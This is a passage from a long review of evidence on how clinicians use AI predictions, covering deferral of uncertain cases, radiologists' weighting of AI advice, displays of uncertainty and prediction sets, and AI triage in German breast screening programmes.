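For diagnosis, the assumption matched clinicians' accuracy well but not the kinds of error they made. Missed diagnoses rose by 7 points and false diagnoses fell by 7, so accuracy hardly changed. A joint risk-coverage curve counts both errors equally, so it would show almost no change. At a 10% decision threshold, where one missed diagnosis is as bad as nine false ones, the same change would be a clear loss.

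Deferral may still have been worthwhile overall. On the 107 good predictions, which both AI groups saw, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction and 83% in the group with deferral. Weighting the good and withheld predictions by number gives overall accuracies of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with deferral. A simulation that used clinicians' unaided readings for the withheld predictions would have put accuracy with deferral at 79%. By this rough calculation, it would have correctly shown a gain from AI with deferral, but overstated it by about a third (5.5 points instead of 4.1).

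### Why might clinicians undertreat?

Jabbour and colleagues offer three explanations. Clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the check on their understanding. They may have thought more about the diseases for which they could see a prediction. Or they may have switched to slower, more analytical thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate the cases as slightly harder when the model deferred (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 1.17 without AI), but this small difference only weakly supports the third explanation.

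The experiment can't distinguish between the first two explanations, which suggest different remedies. If clinicians misread the message, better wording or training might be enough. If the visible predictions distract them, the software might have to hide all its predictions for a patient whenever it withholds one, and clinicians would lose some good advice.

The researchers also broke the results down by training and by experience with AI, without testing the differences for significance.

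| Missed treatments | No AI | Bad prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 32% | 40% | 43% |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 31% | 43% | 41% |
| Experienced with AI | 35% | 38% | 37% |
| Not experienced with AI | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Bad predictions lowered treatment accuracy more for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (from 66% to 48%) than for the physicians (from 62% to 52%). Withholding the predictions also helped the nurse practitioners and physician assistants more, bringing their accuracy back up to 61%, compared with 54% for the physicians.

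Clinicians with AI experience seem to have behaved much as the simulations assume. With deferral, their treatment accuracy was 61%, the same as without AI, and they missed only slightly more treatments. If this is real, the problem might fade as clinicians get used to such tools. However, this group had only 78 participants, and the 95% confidence interval for their 37% runs from 24% to 52%. They were also older than the other participants and more often physicians. And they had only reported using a "clinical decision support tool", which need not involve AI.

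### How far to trust the result

The cases without AI always came first, so the comparison with unaided decisions isn't randomised. The rise in missed treatments with deferral is unlikely to reflect a growing reluctance to treat as the survey went on, because that should also have reduced unneeded treatments, which didn't fall. Fatigue is harder to rule out. The randomised comparison is between showing the bad predictions and withholding them. Showing them led to more unneeded treatments (55% against 41%) but about the same rate of missed ones (41% against 42%).

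The deferral mechanism was also nearly perfect, because the researchers chose the predictions knowing the true diagnoses. Deferral based on a real certainty score would withhold many correct predictions and show some wrong ones, so it would protect clinicians less from bad advice. It is less clear how this would change their reaction to the message.

The preregistered primary outcome was diagnosis. Diagnostic accuracy nearly recovered, and the rise in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant. The finding about missed treatments is therefore secondary, though treatment matters more to patients. The cases were vignettes in an online survey, so respondents couldn't re-examine a patient and faced no consequences for mistakes. The researchers also discarded 13 suspicious responses because they couldn't confirm that the respondents had medical training. The experiment is good evidence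 that researchers can't take the assumption for granted, but only moderate evidence about the size of the error.

### When a deferral message helped

An older experiment, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), found an effect in the opposite direction. The team, which included three of the researchers behind CoDoC, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80 photographs, and the team chose them so that the model was right on exactly half. Each participant saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The last two figures in the table are calculated from the paper's averages.

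| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral made them more accurate, perhaps because they concentrated harder on photographs they expected to be difficult, but showing them the prediction made them less accurate. A prediction without a deferral message lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points when the model was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when the model was right. Bondi and colleagues attribute this to an overlap in difficulty, since photographs that were hard for the model tended to be hard for people too. Most people already agreed with the model when it was right, so its prediction changed few answers, but when it was wrong they were close to guessing and easier to sway.

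Both experiments support hiding unreliable predictions, and in both, people behaved differently when they knew the AI had deferred. The results differ on whether that change was good or bad. The Serengeti task had only one question, so a deferral left participants with no prediction, whereas Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians could still see predictions about other diseases. The baselines also differ, because the Serengeti participants knew that an AI was involved and saw the four messages mixed together. They may have assumed that a photograph without a message was easy, which could have made them careless with those photographs and exaggerated the benefit of the deferral message.

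Bondi and colleagues doubt that the result would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but two people are too few to show much. The experiment with clinicians deserves more weight for clinical purposes.

### Do radiologists combine advice sensibly?

In other workflows, the doctor sees the model's answer and makes the final decision. Researchers can simulate this from stored readings too, by combining the doctor's and the model's opinions with a formula, such as the weighted average in Farzaneh and colleagues' study. This assumes that doctors would combine the opinions about as well as the formula does.

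Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2023, tested how radiologists combine an AI's predictions with their own judgment. They paid teleradiology companies for most of the 227 participants, and a hospital group in Vietnam supplied the rest. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, using the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's probabilities, or with both. The researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer for each patient, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those experts.

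The AI, a 2019 algorithm that saw only the X-ray, ranked patients by risk better than 78% of the participating radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.85. The best formula for combining the radiologist's opinion with the AI's prediction would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' own about 18% closer to them, but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did improve their accuracy.

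The average hides two opposite effects. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and got worse when its probability was somewhere in the middle. That is surprising, since someone who handles evidence correctly can't do worse on average by getting more of it. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the reports of radiologists who had read the same case both with and without AI:

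final log-odds = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds of the radiologist's own opinion

In the fitted model, b is the weight radiologists give the AI's evidence, which is the amount its prediction should shift the log-odds, and d is the weight they give their own assessment. Correct updating means that both weights are 1 and that the AI's evidence excludes whatever the radiologist has already taken into account. The best fit had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own view, although both came from the same X-ray.

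Suppose 10% of patients have a disease. A radiologist notices a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the risk at 50%, then sees that the AI's estimate is 30%. The AI's estimate already reflects the same shadow but gives it less weight. If only 35% of patients with this pair of estimates have the disease, she should lower her estimate to 35%. A radiologist who follows the fitted formula would instead raise it to 59%, because the AI's 30% is three times the base rate and so counts as evidence for the disease.

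Underweighting the AI would, by itself, only reduce its benefit. Agarwal and colleagues proved that a radiologist who makes only this mistake, and weighs her own opinion correctly, never does worse with the AI than without it. Harm in the middle range requires the second mistake. They sorted the unaided readings by how the second mistake should affect them, then checked what had actually happened. Error, measured as the gap between the reported probability and the correct answer, averaged 0.22.

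| Expected effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

The gain in the first group almost exactly cancelled the losses in the other two, so the AI seemed to make no difference.

The researchers didn't preregister this part of the analysis, and they defined the correct answer by a panel's opinion, not a proven diagnosis. Results were similar under several other definitions, including one restricted to cases on which the panel was clear. The participants also had little chance to learn, since they weren't using the AI in daily practice with feedback on their mistakes.

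A newer experiment found both mistakes outside radiology. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of possible urinary tract infection. Each physician then saw a test result from either an AI tool or an ordinary urine dipstick. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%, but physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. About a third practically ignored it.

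Huang and colleagues also told physicians that the AI had already taken the dipstick result into account, and then showed them both results. With these accuracies, a positive AI result should raise a physician's estimate of the risk from 50% to 67%, and a positive dipstick should not change it further. Counting the dipstick again as independent evidence would raise the estimate to 80%. Physicians updated their estimates almost exactly as much as when the two results were independent, and they prescribed more antibiotics as a result.

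### Radiologists' confidence in their own judgment

These are averages, and individual radiologists differed a good deal. About 48% became more accurate with the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalyzes the same data to examine whether radiologists' judgments of their own reliability predict who gains.

Martin compared each radiologist's average confidence with her accuracy, using only readings made without AI. If she is 95% sure of her yes/no answers on average and 90% of them are right, the gap is 5 percentage points. Across the 15 X-ray findings he included, accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. This small gain doesn't contradict Agarwal and colleagues' main results, which cover only two findings and use a different measure.

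Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more from the AI, plausibly because they could better tell when they were likely to be wrong and should rely on it. A gap one standard deviation smaller went with an extra 0.49 points of improvement, nearly as much as the average gain. Less accurate radiologists also gained more than others with a similar gap, plausibly because they had more room to improve.

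The evidence for the role of confidence is fairly weak, though. The gap was associated with improvement only after adjusting for accuracy, and that association was no longer statistically significant when Martin measured the radiologists' calibration with ECE or used only readings with clinical history. The analysis wasn't preregistered, and an association can't show that training radiologists to judge their own reliability would make them better at using AI. Martin also co-authored the study that first reported the pattern, among members of the public.

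### Correcting a simulated curve

None of this means that researchers have to give up joint curves. They could keep the stored readings for most of the calculation and replace the part that depends on behaviour with measurements. For a yes/no diagnosis with deferral, the corrected joint risk at coverage τ would be

Rₘ(τ) + q₁(τ) × m(τ) + q₀(τ) × f(τ)

As before, Rₘ is the number of errors the model makes on the cases it answers, divided by the total number of patients. q₁ is the share of all patients who have the disease and whose case the model defers, and q₀ is the share who don't have it and whose case the model defers. On the deferred cases, m is the rate at which doctors miss the disease and f is the rate at which they raise false alarms, both measured after they have seen the deferral message.

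In the earlier example of 1,000 ovarian scans, the model made 40 errors on the 800 scans it answered, and doctors made 40 on the other 200. Suppose 80 of those 200 women had cancer, and doctors missed 20% of the cancers and raised false alarms for 20% of the healthy women. If the deferral message changes the odds of each error as much as it did for treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, missed cancers rise from 16 to 23 and false alarms from 24 to 25, so the total is 88 errors instead of 80. That is still fewer than the model alone (110) or the doctors alone (120) would make, but doctors miss seven more cancers. The hospital should also defer somewhat less, because deferring a group of scans now reduces errors only if the model is wrong on more than about 24% of them, rather than 20%.

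These numbers only illustrate the method, since nobody knows whether a result from respiratory failure applies to ovarian scans. A hospital or developer would need to take its own measurements by having the same doctors read deferred cases both with the message and without any AI, in random order. In one of their designs, Agarwal and colleagues left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient, and found no sign that an AI prediction from an earlier session still influenced the radiologists. To detect a rise in missed disease from 31% to 42%, researchers would need roughly 300 independent readings of diseased patients in each condition. They should also repeat the measurement at two or three levels of coverage, because a message that appears on one case in twenty is probably a stronger sign of difficulty than one that appears on every second case.

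Agarwal and colleagues have already built a curve from measured behaviour for workflows in which doctors see the model's answer. For each level of the AI's prediction, they estimated the cost of errors by the AI alone, by radiologists alone and by radiologists with the AI. They then assigned each case to the best option, given the price of a radiologist's time. Radiologists took part in at most 51% of the cases, and in most of those they worked without the AI. The plan with the fewest costly errors also saved about $4.90 per case compared with having a radiologist read every case.

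This curve still relies on part of the original assumption. The figures for radiologists alone come from readings without an AI prediction, rather than readings in which radiologists knew that a system had chosen the case for them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could change what radiologists expect of a case. Researchers could address this by adding a fourth option to the comparison, a radiologist who has been told that the model deferred.

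## Does showing uncertainty improve clinicians' decisions?

A hospital can show the doctor a doubtful prediction along with its uncertainty and let the doctor decide, instead of withholding the prediction. The display might be a probability, a list of possible diagnoses, the model's record on similar patients, or a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

To learn whether showing uncertainty helps, researchers need to compare clinicians who see only the AI's predictions with clinicians who see the same predictions and their uncertainty. Comparing clinicians who see both with clinicians who have no AI isn't enough. Suppose dermatologists diagnose 64% of skin lesions correctly on their own and 77% after seeing outputs such as "melanoma, 85%". The predicted diagnoses could account for the whole gain, even without the percentages. Few of the studies with clinicians have compared predictions with and without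 uncertainty.

### Probabilities for skin lesions

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) studied 302 raters from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. The raters sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into three malignant and four benign categories, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help.

| Help | Effect on accuracy | Average time per image |
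|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | 4.6 seconds |
| AI's probability that the lesion is malignant | No improvement | 5.2 seconds |
| Similar images with known diagnoses, chosen by the AI | No improvement | 16.5 seconds |
| How often earlier human raters chose each diagnosis | Rose | 4.5 seconds |

Only the two displays that pointed to a specific diagnosis helped. A probability of malignancy doesn't show whether a lesion is a melanoma or a basal cell carcinoma, so its use in this task was bound to be limited. Tschandl and colleagues acknowledge that it might still help in deciding whether to take a biopsy. No group saw the AI's top diagnosis without a probability, so we can't tell from the study how much of the 13-point gain came from the probabilities.

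Some evidence suggests that the AI's probabilities influenced raters' decisions. Raters who disagreed with the AI changed their minds more often when it gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. When they kept their answer, the AI had usually ranked it second or third, which they couldn't have learned from a label alone. But the AI may have given its highest probabilities for lesions that raters would have recognised on a second look anyway, in which case the probabilities didn't cause the changes.

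The gain also depended on the rater. The least experienced raters changed 26% of their diagnoses, and the most experienced changed 15%. Experts gained about 13 points on images they had been unsure about and nothing on images they had been confident about.

In a further test with 155 raters, the researchers swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. The median gain of 9.5 points became a median loss of 6.3 points, and raters at every level of experience did worse. This is good evidence that a confident wrong answer can mislead experts. The test doesn't show whether an accurately low probability would have protected them, because the swap gave the wrong diagnosis the high probability originally assigned to the right one.

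In a smaller part of the study, dermatologists reconsidered their earlier treatment decisions about suspicious lesions, this time with the AI's probabilities and without knowing that they had already seen the patient. They switched from removal to monitoring for 7 of 45 benign lesions, and the number of malignant lesions switched the same way did not increase. Only 11 dermatologists took part, and again nobody saw the AI's diagnosis without its probabilities.

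### Smaller studies with clinicians

In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* (Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2022), four radiologists judged whether 200 suspicious breast lesions on mammograms were benign or malignant. They then saw a heatmap of the image regions that had influenced the AI most, and after that the AI's prediction and certainty score. Their average accuracy was 75.0% without help, 75.3% with the heatmap, and 77.8% once they had also seen the prediction and certainty score.

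The radiologists all saw the heatmap first, then the prediction and certainty score together. The gain reported for this last step could therefore come from the prediction, the score, their combination with the heatmap, or simply another look at the images. Another look could have changed some answers by itself, because the radiologists' two unaided readings of the same images, six weeks apart, showed only fair to moderate agreement. All four radiologists said that the score affected their trust in the AI, and two considered it more important to their final answer than the prediction.

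In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (August 2026), Wang, Duell and colleagues conclude that uncertainty estimates alone are not enough to prevent overconfidence in the model, but they had very little data. They showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with an AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. Six of the predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with those six in 12 of 30 responses.

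But the researchers had chosen the images so that three of the six wrong predictions had low uncertainty. On those images, an expert who relied on the score would have agreed with the wrong prediction. The study also had no group without a score, and experts might have accepted even more wrong predictions without one. The result shows that experts sometimes accept wrong predictions even when they see an uncertainty score, but not whether the score makes this more or less likely.

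*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) reports a trial that made the right comparison. Nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on spinal scans, with and without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, their trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their average review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Among residents, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7.

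These figures don't show whether the physicians became better at spotting bad outlines. Higher trust and faster review are good if the outlines are right, but automation bias would have the same effects. A useful display should raise trust in good outlines and lower it in bad ones, and an average over all outlines can't show whether that happened.

Clinicians may also barely react to a certainty score. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) measured clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. Before they could see the AI's certainty, they rated their confidence at 7.54 when that certainty was high and 7.47 when it was low. When they saw the certainty alongside an explanation, the ratings were 7.82 and 7.69. The gap widened by only 0.06 points, and the explanations may account for some of that because they were added at the same time.

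### Past performance on similar cases

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) recommends local reliability signals to physicians, based on a controlled study with 272 participants. These signals show how often a model has been right about patients similar to the current one.

The original study, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), recruited American adults online rather than physicians and gave them a non-medical task. Participants used personal details such as age, education and occupation to guess whether someone earned more than $80,000. After 10 practice questions, each participant answered 40 more and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right on 32 of the 40.

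The researchers produced the local signal by training a separate decision tree to predict where the AI would make mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the AI's accuracy for "similar individuals", for example 82.5%. The tree was only 66% accurate at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

Four groups saw the AI's answer with different information about its reliability, and a fifth had no AI. The last three columns of the table compare participants' odds of following the AI with those in the group that saw only its answer. "Low" and "high" mean that the AI's displayed reliability was below or above its overall accuracy of 80%.

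| Display | Correct decisions | AI right | AI wrong, reliability low | AI wrong, reliability high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| AI's answer | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Answer and certainty score | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Answer and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

This design isolates the effect of uncertainty because four of the groups saw the same answers. However, the published tests of overall accuracy compare each display with the group that had no AI, which the researchers recruited separately. The fairer comparison is with the group that saw only the AI's answer. By a rough calculation from the reported results, the certainty score's 3.5-point advantage over that group is borderline statistically significant, and the similar-case figure's 2.5-point advantage is not significant.

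However, both displays made people more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong but looked reliable. If someone would otherwise have followed 85% of such answers, multiplying the odds by 2.8 would raise that to 94%. When the AI was wrong and looked unreliable, people followed it less, and a starting rate of 60% would fall to about 48%. The researchers had made four of the eight wrong answers look reliable and four look unreliable, so these two effects partly cancelled out. Much of the overall gain seems to have come from people accepting right answers more often.

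In the original results, the local signal nearly doubled the odds of following the AI's confident wrong answers, compared with showing only the AI's answer. That comparison doesn't support Gurney and colleagues' statement that the signal was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The signal did less harm than the certainty score, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

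The main advantage one would hope for from a record on similar cases is that it exposes mistakes the certainty score misses. The study could not have shown this either, because Behzad and colleagues selected questions for which the two displays always fell on the same side of 80%. Whenever the certainty score was misleadingly high, so was the figure for similar cases.

For rare conditions, a hospital would have few similar patients from which to estimate a model's accuracy. If the model has been right on 18 of 20 such patients, the display would show 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. Including less similar patients would narrow the interval but make the figure less relevant to the patient being treated.

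### What a prediction set leaves out

A prediction set names the alternative diagnoses, which a certainty score doesn't, but its coverage guarantee applies only to a hospital's patients as a whole. Suppose 8% of women with ovarian masses have cancer. A program that lists only "benign" for every woman would include the true diagnosis for 92% of them, which exceeds a 90% target, but it would miss every cancer. A less extreme method could also reach 90% overall if its sets included the true diagnosis for 95% of 900 women with common masses but only 45% of 100 women with rare ones.

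Hullman and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual patient without assumptions about how the data arise. Developers can aim for the target coverage within each of several groups they choose in advance, such as women before and after menopause, but they need enough cases in each group.

The number of cases the developer sets aside to choose the cut-off also matters, which the usual guarantee obscures. In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) point out that the guarantee is an average over possible samples of these cases, as well as over new patients. It would describe a hospital's experience if the hospital repeatedly drew a new sample and reset the cut-off. In practice, a hospital does this once or rarely, so its results depend on the sample it happened to get.

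Kladny and colleagues tested this on images of colon tissue with nine possible labels and a target coverage of 90%. When they set aside only 10 cases, 19% of the samples produced coverage below 85%. The shortfall disappeared when they set aside 200.

A short calculation gives nearly the same figure. With 10 cases and a 90% target, the method sets the cut-off at the worst of the 10 values. Coverage falls below 85% only if all 10 cases come from the easiest 85% of patients, which has a probability of 0.85 to the power of 10, or about 20%. Average coverage over many such samples is still 91%, in line with the theory. A hospital that wants reliable coverage for a rare tumour would need about 200 cases of that tumour alone.

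Even a prediction set with perfect coverage can be hard to act on. Hullman and colleagues stress that a set doesn't show which of its members are more likely. In the earlier ovarian example with a cut-off of 0.90, every woman whose risk is between 10% and 90% gets the set "benign or malignant", so doctors would see the same set for a woman at 12% as for a woman at 85%.

With a probability and a decision threshold, the best action follows directly. With a set, it depends on what else the doctor knows and how she combines it with the set, and Hullman and colleagues describe several possible strategies:

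- She forms her own opinion and checks whether it is in the set.
- She considers only the diagnoses in the set, which saves effort when there are many possibilities.
- She prepares for the worst diagnosis in the set. This is the best policy for someone who wants to limit the worst case and knows nothing beyond the set and its coverage.

The first strategy can go wrong if she takes the guarantee too literally. Suppose she gives diagnoses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 33% and 17%, and a 95% set contains only B and C. She might raise the combined probability of B and C to 95% and keep the ratio between them, which makes B 63%, C 32% and A 5%. But among patients who get this set, A could be the true diagnosis much more or less than 5% of the time.

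The third strategy lets the developer influence referrals in a way that is easy to overlook. In the ovarian example, the set includes "malignant" whenever the risk is at least 10%, so a doctor who prepares for the worst would refer every woman at or above that level. The cut-off becomes the doctor's decision threshold, although the developer chose it to reach a coverage target and never weighed unnecessary operations against missed cancers.

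### Trials of prediction sets

The best evidence that prediction sets help people comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered trial with 450 members of the public. The three tasks were recognising objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, naming the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences from Wikipedia. Participants saw no AI output, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal prediction set.

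The researchers matched the two kinds of list on coverage, which is how often a list contains the correct answer. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7, 2.5 and 1.8 answers across the three tasks, and their length varied with the model's certainty. People were more accurate with the conformal sets than with the fixed lists on all three tasks (59.1% against 55.4% on the emotion task), but they weren't consistently faster.

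This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of showing uncertainty, but the conformal sets were also shorter on average, and length alone affects accuracy. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with slightly longer conformal sets (2.8 answers on average), accuracy was only 56.9%. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and that benefit is hard to distinguish from the benefit of being told the answer by a model that is usually right. No group saw the model's top answer alone or with a certainty score, so the trial can't show that a set is better than either.

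On two of the three tasks, people with prediction sets were less accurate than the model's top answer. The model identified 67% of the emotions correctly, 8 percentage points more than people who had its sets.

Sets can also help some groups more than others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), sets usually made people more accurate, but on two of three tasks accuracy improved more for cases from some groups than from others. Equalising coverage between the groups made this disparity worse, probably because a model needs longer sets to reach the same coverage for a group whose cases are harder to classify, and longer sets are less useful. A hospital that equalised coverage between younger and older women could therefore make diagnostic accuracy less equal between them.

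Trials in which clinicians use prediction sets seem to be rare. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) calls for future randomised trials with radiologists. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compares prediction sets with the diagnoses several experts gave the same images. The sets reliably contained the true diagnosis but often added unlikely ones. This makes them longer than an expert's own list, and the results with the public suggest that the extra length would make the sets less useful.

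### Uncertainty in words

Chatbots usually convey certainty through wording, and people may think a model is more certain than it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared language models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. Readers who saw a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's confidence, readers became better at judging which answers to believe.

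A hedge is useful only if it appears on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this with a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to find it among 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has chosen. The researchers showed recordings to 210 people, who judged whether the AI had picked the right piece.

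With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices and couldn't tell them from the right ones. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and added a hedge if the choice was wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones. Part of this improvement came from the precise description. The researchers also used the correct answers to decide where to place the hedges, which made the hedges unrealistically accurate.

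They then placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUCmis of about 0.55, barely better than chance. Those hedges didn't improve people's decisions and could do more harm than good.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 medical questions, 80 of them correctly, and doctors accept 75% of both the correct and the incorrect answers. A hedge lowers acceptance to 35%.

| Hedged answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
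|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 15 |
| All 20 wrong answers | 60 | 7 |
| 5 wrong and 15 right answers | 54 | 13 |

In the last row, the hedges stop doctors from accepting two wrong answers, but also six right ones. That could still be worthwhile if the wrong answers are dangerous enough, but a developer couldn't assume that.

Models also seldom express uncertainty unless prompted. In the puzzle, they responded to only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions with a request for clarification, depending on the model. When the researchers separately prompted a model to state how likely each piece was, its stated probabilities separated right choices from wrong ones moderately well (AUCmis 0.65) and had an ECE of 0.15. The probabilities it assigned to its own actions averaged 97%, although it was right only 53% of the time. Developers may therefore get better hedges by first prompting the model for probabilities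 and then wording the message.

Neither experiment tested physicians. Specialists may recognise a wrong answer however it is worded, or they may be so used to cautious phrases in medical reports that a hedge has no effect on them.

### What a fair trial would compare

There is some evidence that certainty scores and conformal prediction sets help, but all of it comes from members of the public doing everyday tasks, and the evidence for scores is mixed. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted AI advice more often when its certainty score was high than when it was low, but their decisions didn't improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Stating a model's overall accuracy made little difference, and a record of similar cases did no better than an ordinary certainty score. Clinicians were much more accurate when shown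 probabilities across several diagnoses, but no study has separated the effect of the probabilities from the effect of the diagnosis itself.

A trial could do this with stored cases. Clinicians would first give a diagnosis alone and then look again with one of five displays.

| Group | Second look includes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The case only | Measures the effect of looking twice |
| 2 | Model's diagnosis | Against group 1, measures the effect of advice |
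| 3 | Diagnosis and certainty score | Against group 2, measures the effect of uncertainty |
| 4 | Diagnosis and a score from another, random case | Against group 3, tests whether clinicians use what the score says |
| 5 | Prediction set | Against group 3, compares two displays of uncertainty |

Researchers can easily forget to include a comparison group that reads the cases twice without AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents read mammograms, saw an AI's output and read them again. Their confidence changed in 19% of readings and their classification in 10%. Because the study had no such comparison group, the researchers couldn't attribute the higher confidence to the AI.

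The fourth group, which would see meaningless scores, would address the problem in the spinal tuberculosis trial. If these physicians also trust the model more and work faster, the display is merely reassuring them.

The trial should also include confident mistakes as often as the model makes them in practice. In the income study, uncertainty displays helped when the model's mistakes had low confidence scores and hurt when they had high ones. A trial that included only one kind of mistake would therefore make a display look either helpful or harmful. The main outcome should be net benefit, as in the calibration experiment proposed earlier.

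By the earlier estimate, detecting a 3-point gain in accuracy would take roughly 2,600 independent readings per group, or 13,000 across the five groups. A trial of about this size is feasible, since Tschandl and colleagues collected 13,428 ratings over the internet in 2020. However, repeated readings by the same clinicians would provide somewhat less information than independent ones.

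## Does routing patients by AI certainty work in screening programmes?

Most of the experiments described so far used stored cases, but breast screening programmes have used AI scores on hundreds of thousands of women, partly to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. In most European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram and a further discussion settles doubtful cases. The programme recalls the woman for more tests if cancer is still suspected. Fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer at a given screening, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal scans. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. The radiologists may have missed it, or it may have grown quickly.

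### A simulation on German scans

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated letting AI decide only the cases where its certainty was high. The AI gave each scan a malignancy score between 0 and 1, then labelled it normal if the score was below a lower cut-off and suspicious if it was above an upper one. Radiologists read the remaining scans without seeing the AI's output. Like the CoDoC team, the researchers took the radiologists' decisions from old records.

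The table shows results for 82,851 scans from two sites that the model had not seen in training, weighted to match the mix of scans in the real programme.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise one radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was worse than the average radiologist, but the two together did better than either alone. The AI also correctly cleared 63% of the scans. However, sensitivity was measured only on cancers that the programme had found with two readers. Double reading would score 100% by definition, so the simulation compares the joint system with one radiologist rather than the two who normally read each scan. It also leaves out interval cancers, so it can't show how often the AI would have cleared or caught a cancer that both radiologists missed.

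### From simulation to routine care

Vara, the company that funded the simulation, sells a later version of the system. The PRAIM study followed its use at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women, of whom 260,739 had at least one radiologist who used the AI. Some of the researchers worked for Vara. The AI had a much smaller role than in the simulation.

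| AI's score | In the simulation | In PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Low | AI clears the scan | A radiologist reads the scan, which carries a "normal" tag |
| In between | A radiologist reads the scan | A radiologist reads the scan |
| High | AI labels the scan suspicious | A radiologist reads the scan and gets a warning only if she calls it normal |

Two radiologists still read every scan in PRAIM, so any benefit had to come from how they responded to the AI's tags and warnings. The AI tagged 57% of all scans as normal. Among women in the AI group, 1.5% of scans scored high enough for a warning. In 2,233 cases, a radiologist called such a scan normal and then saw the warning. Radiologists changed their reading in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 52% of warnings, whereas the simulation had assumed they would accept them all. Eisemann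 and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because often only one of the two radiologists used the AI, and the other might have found some of these cancers.

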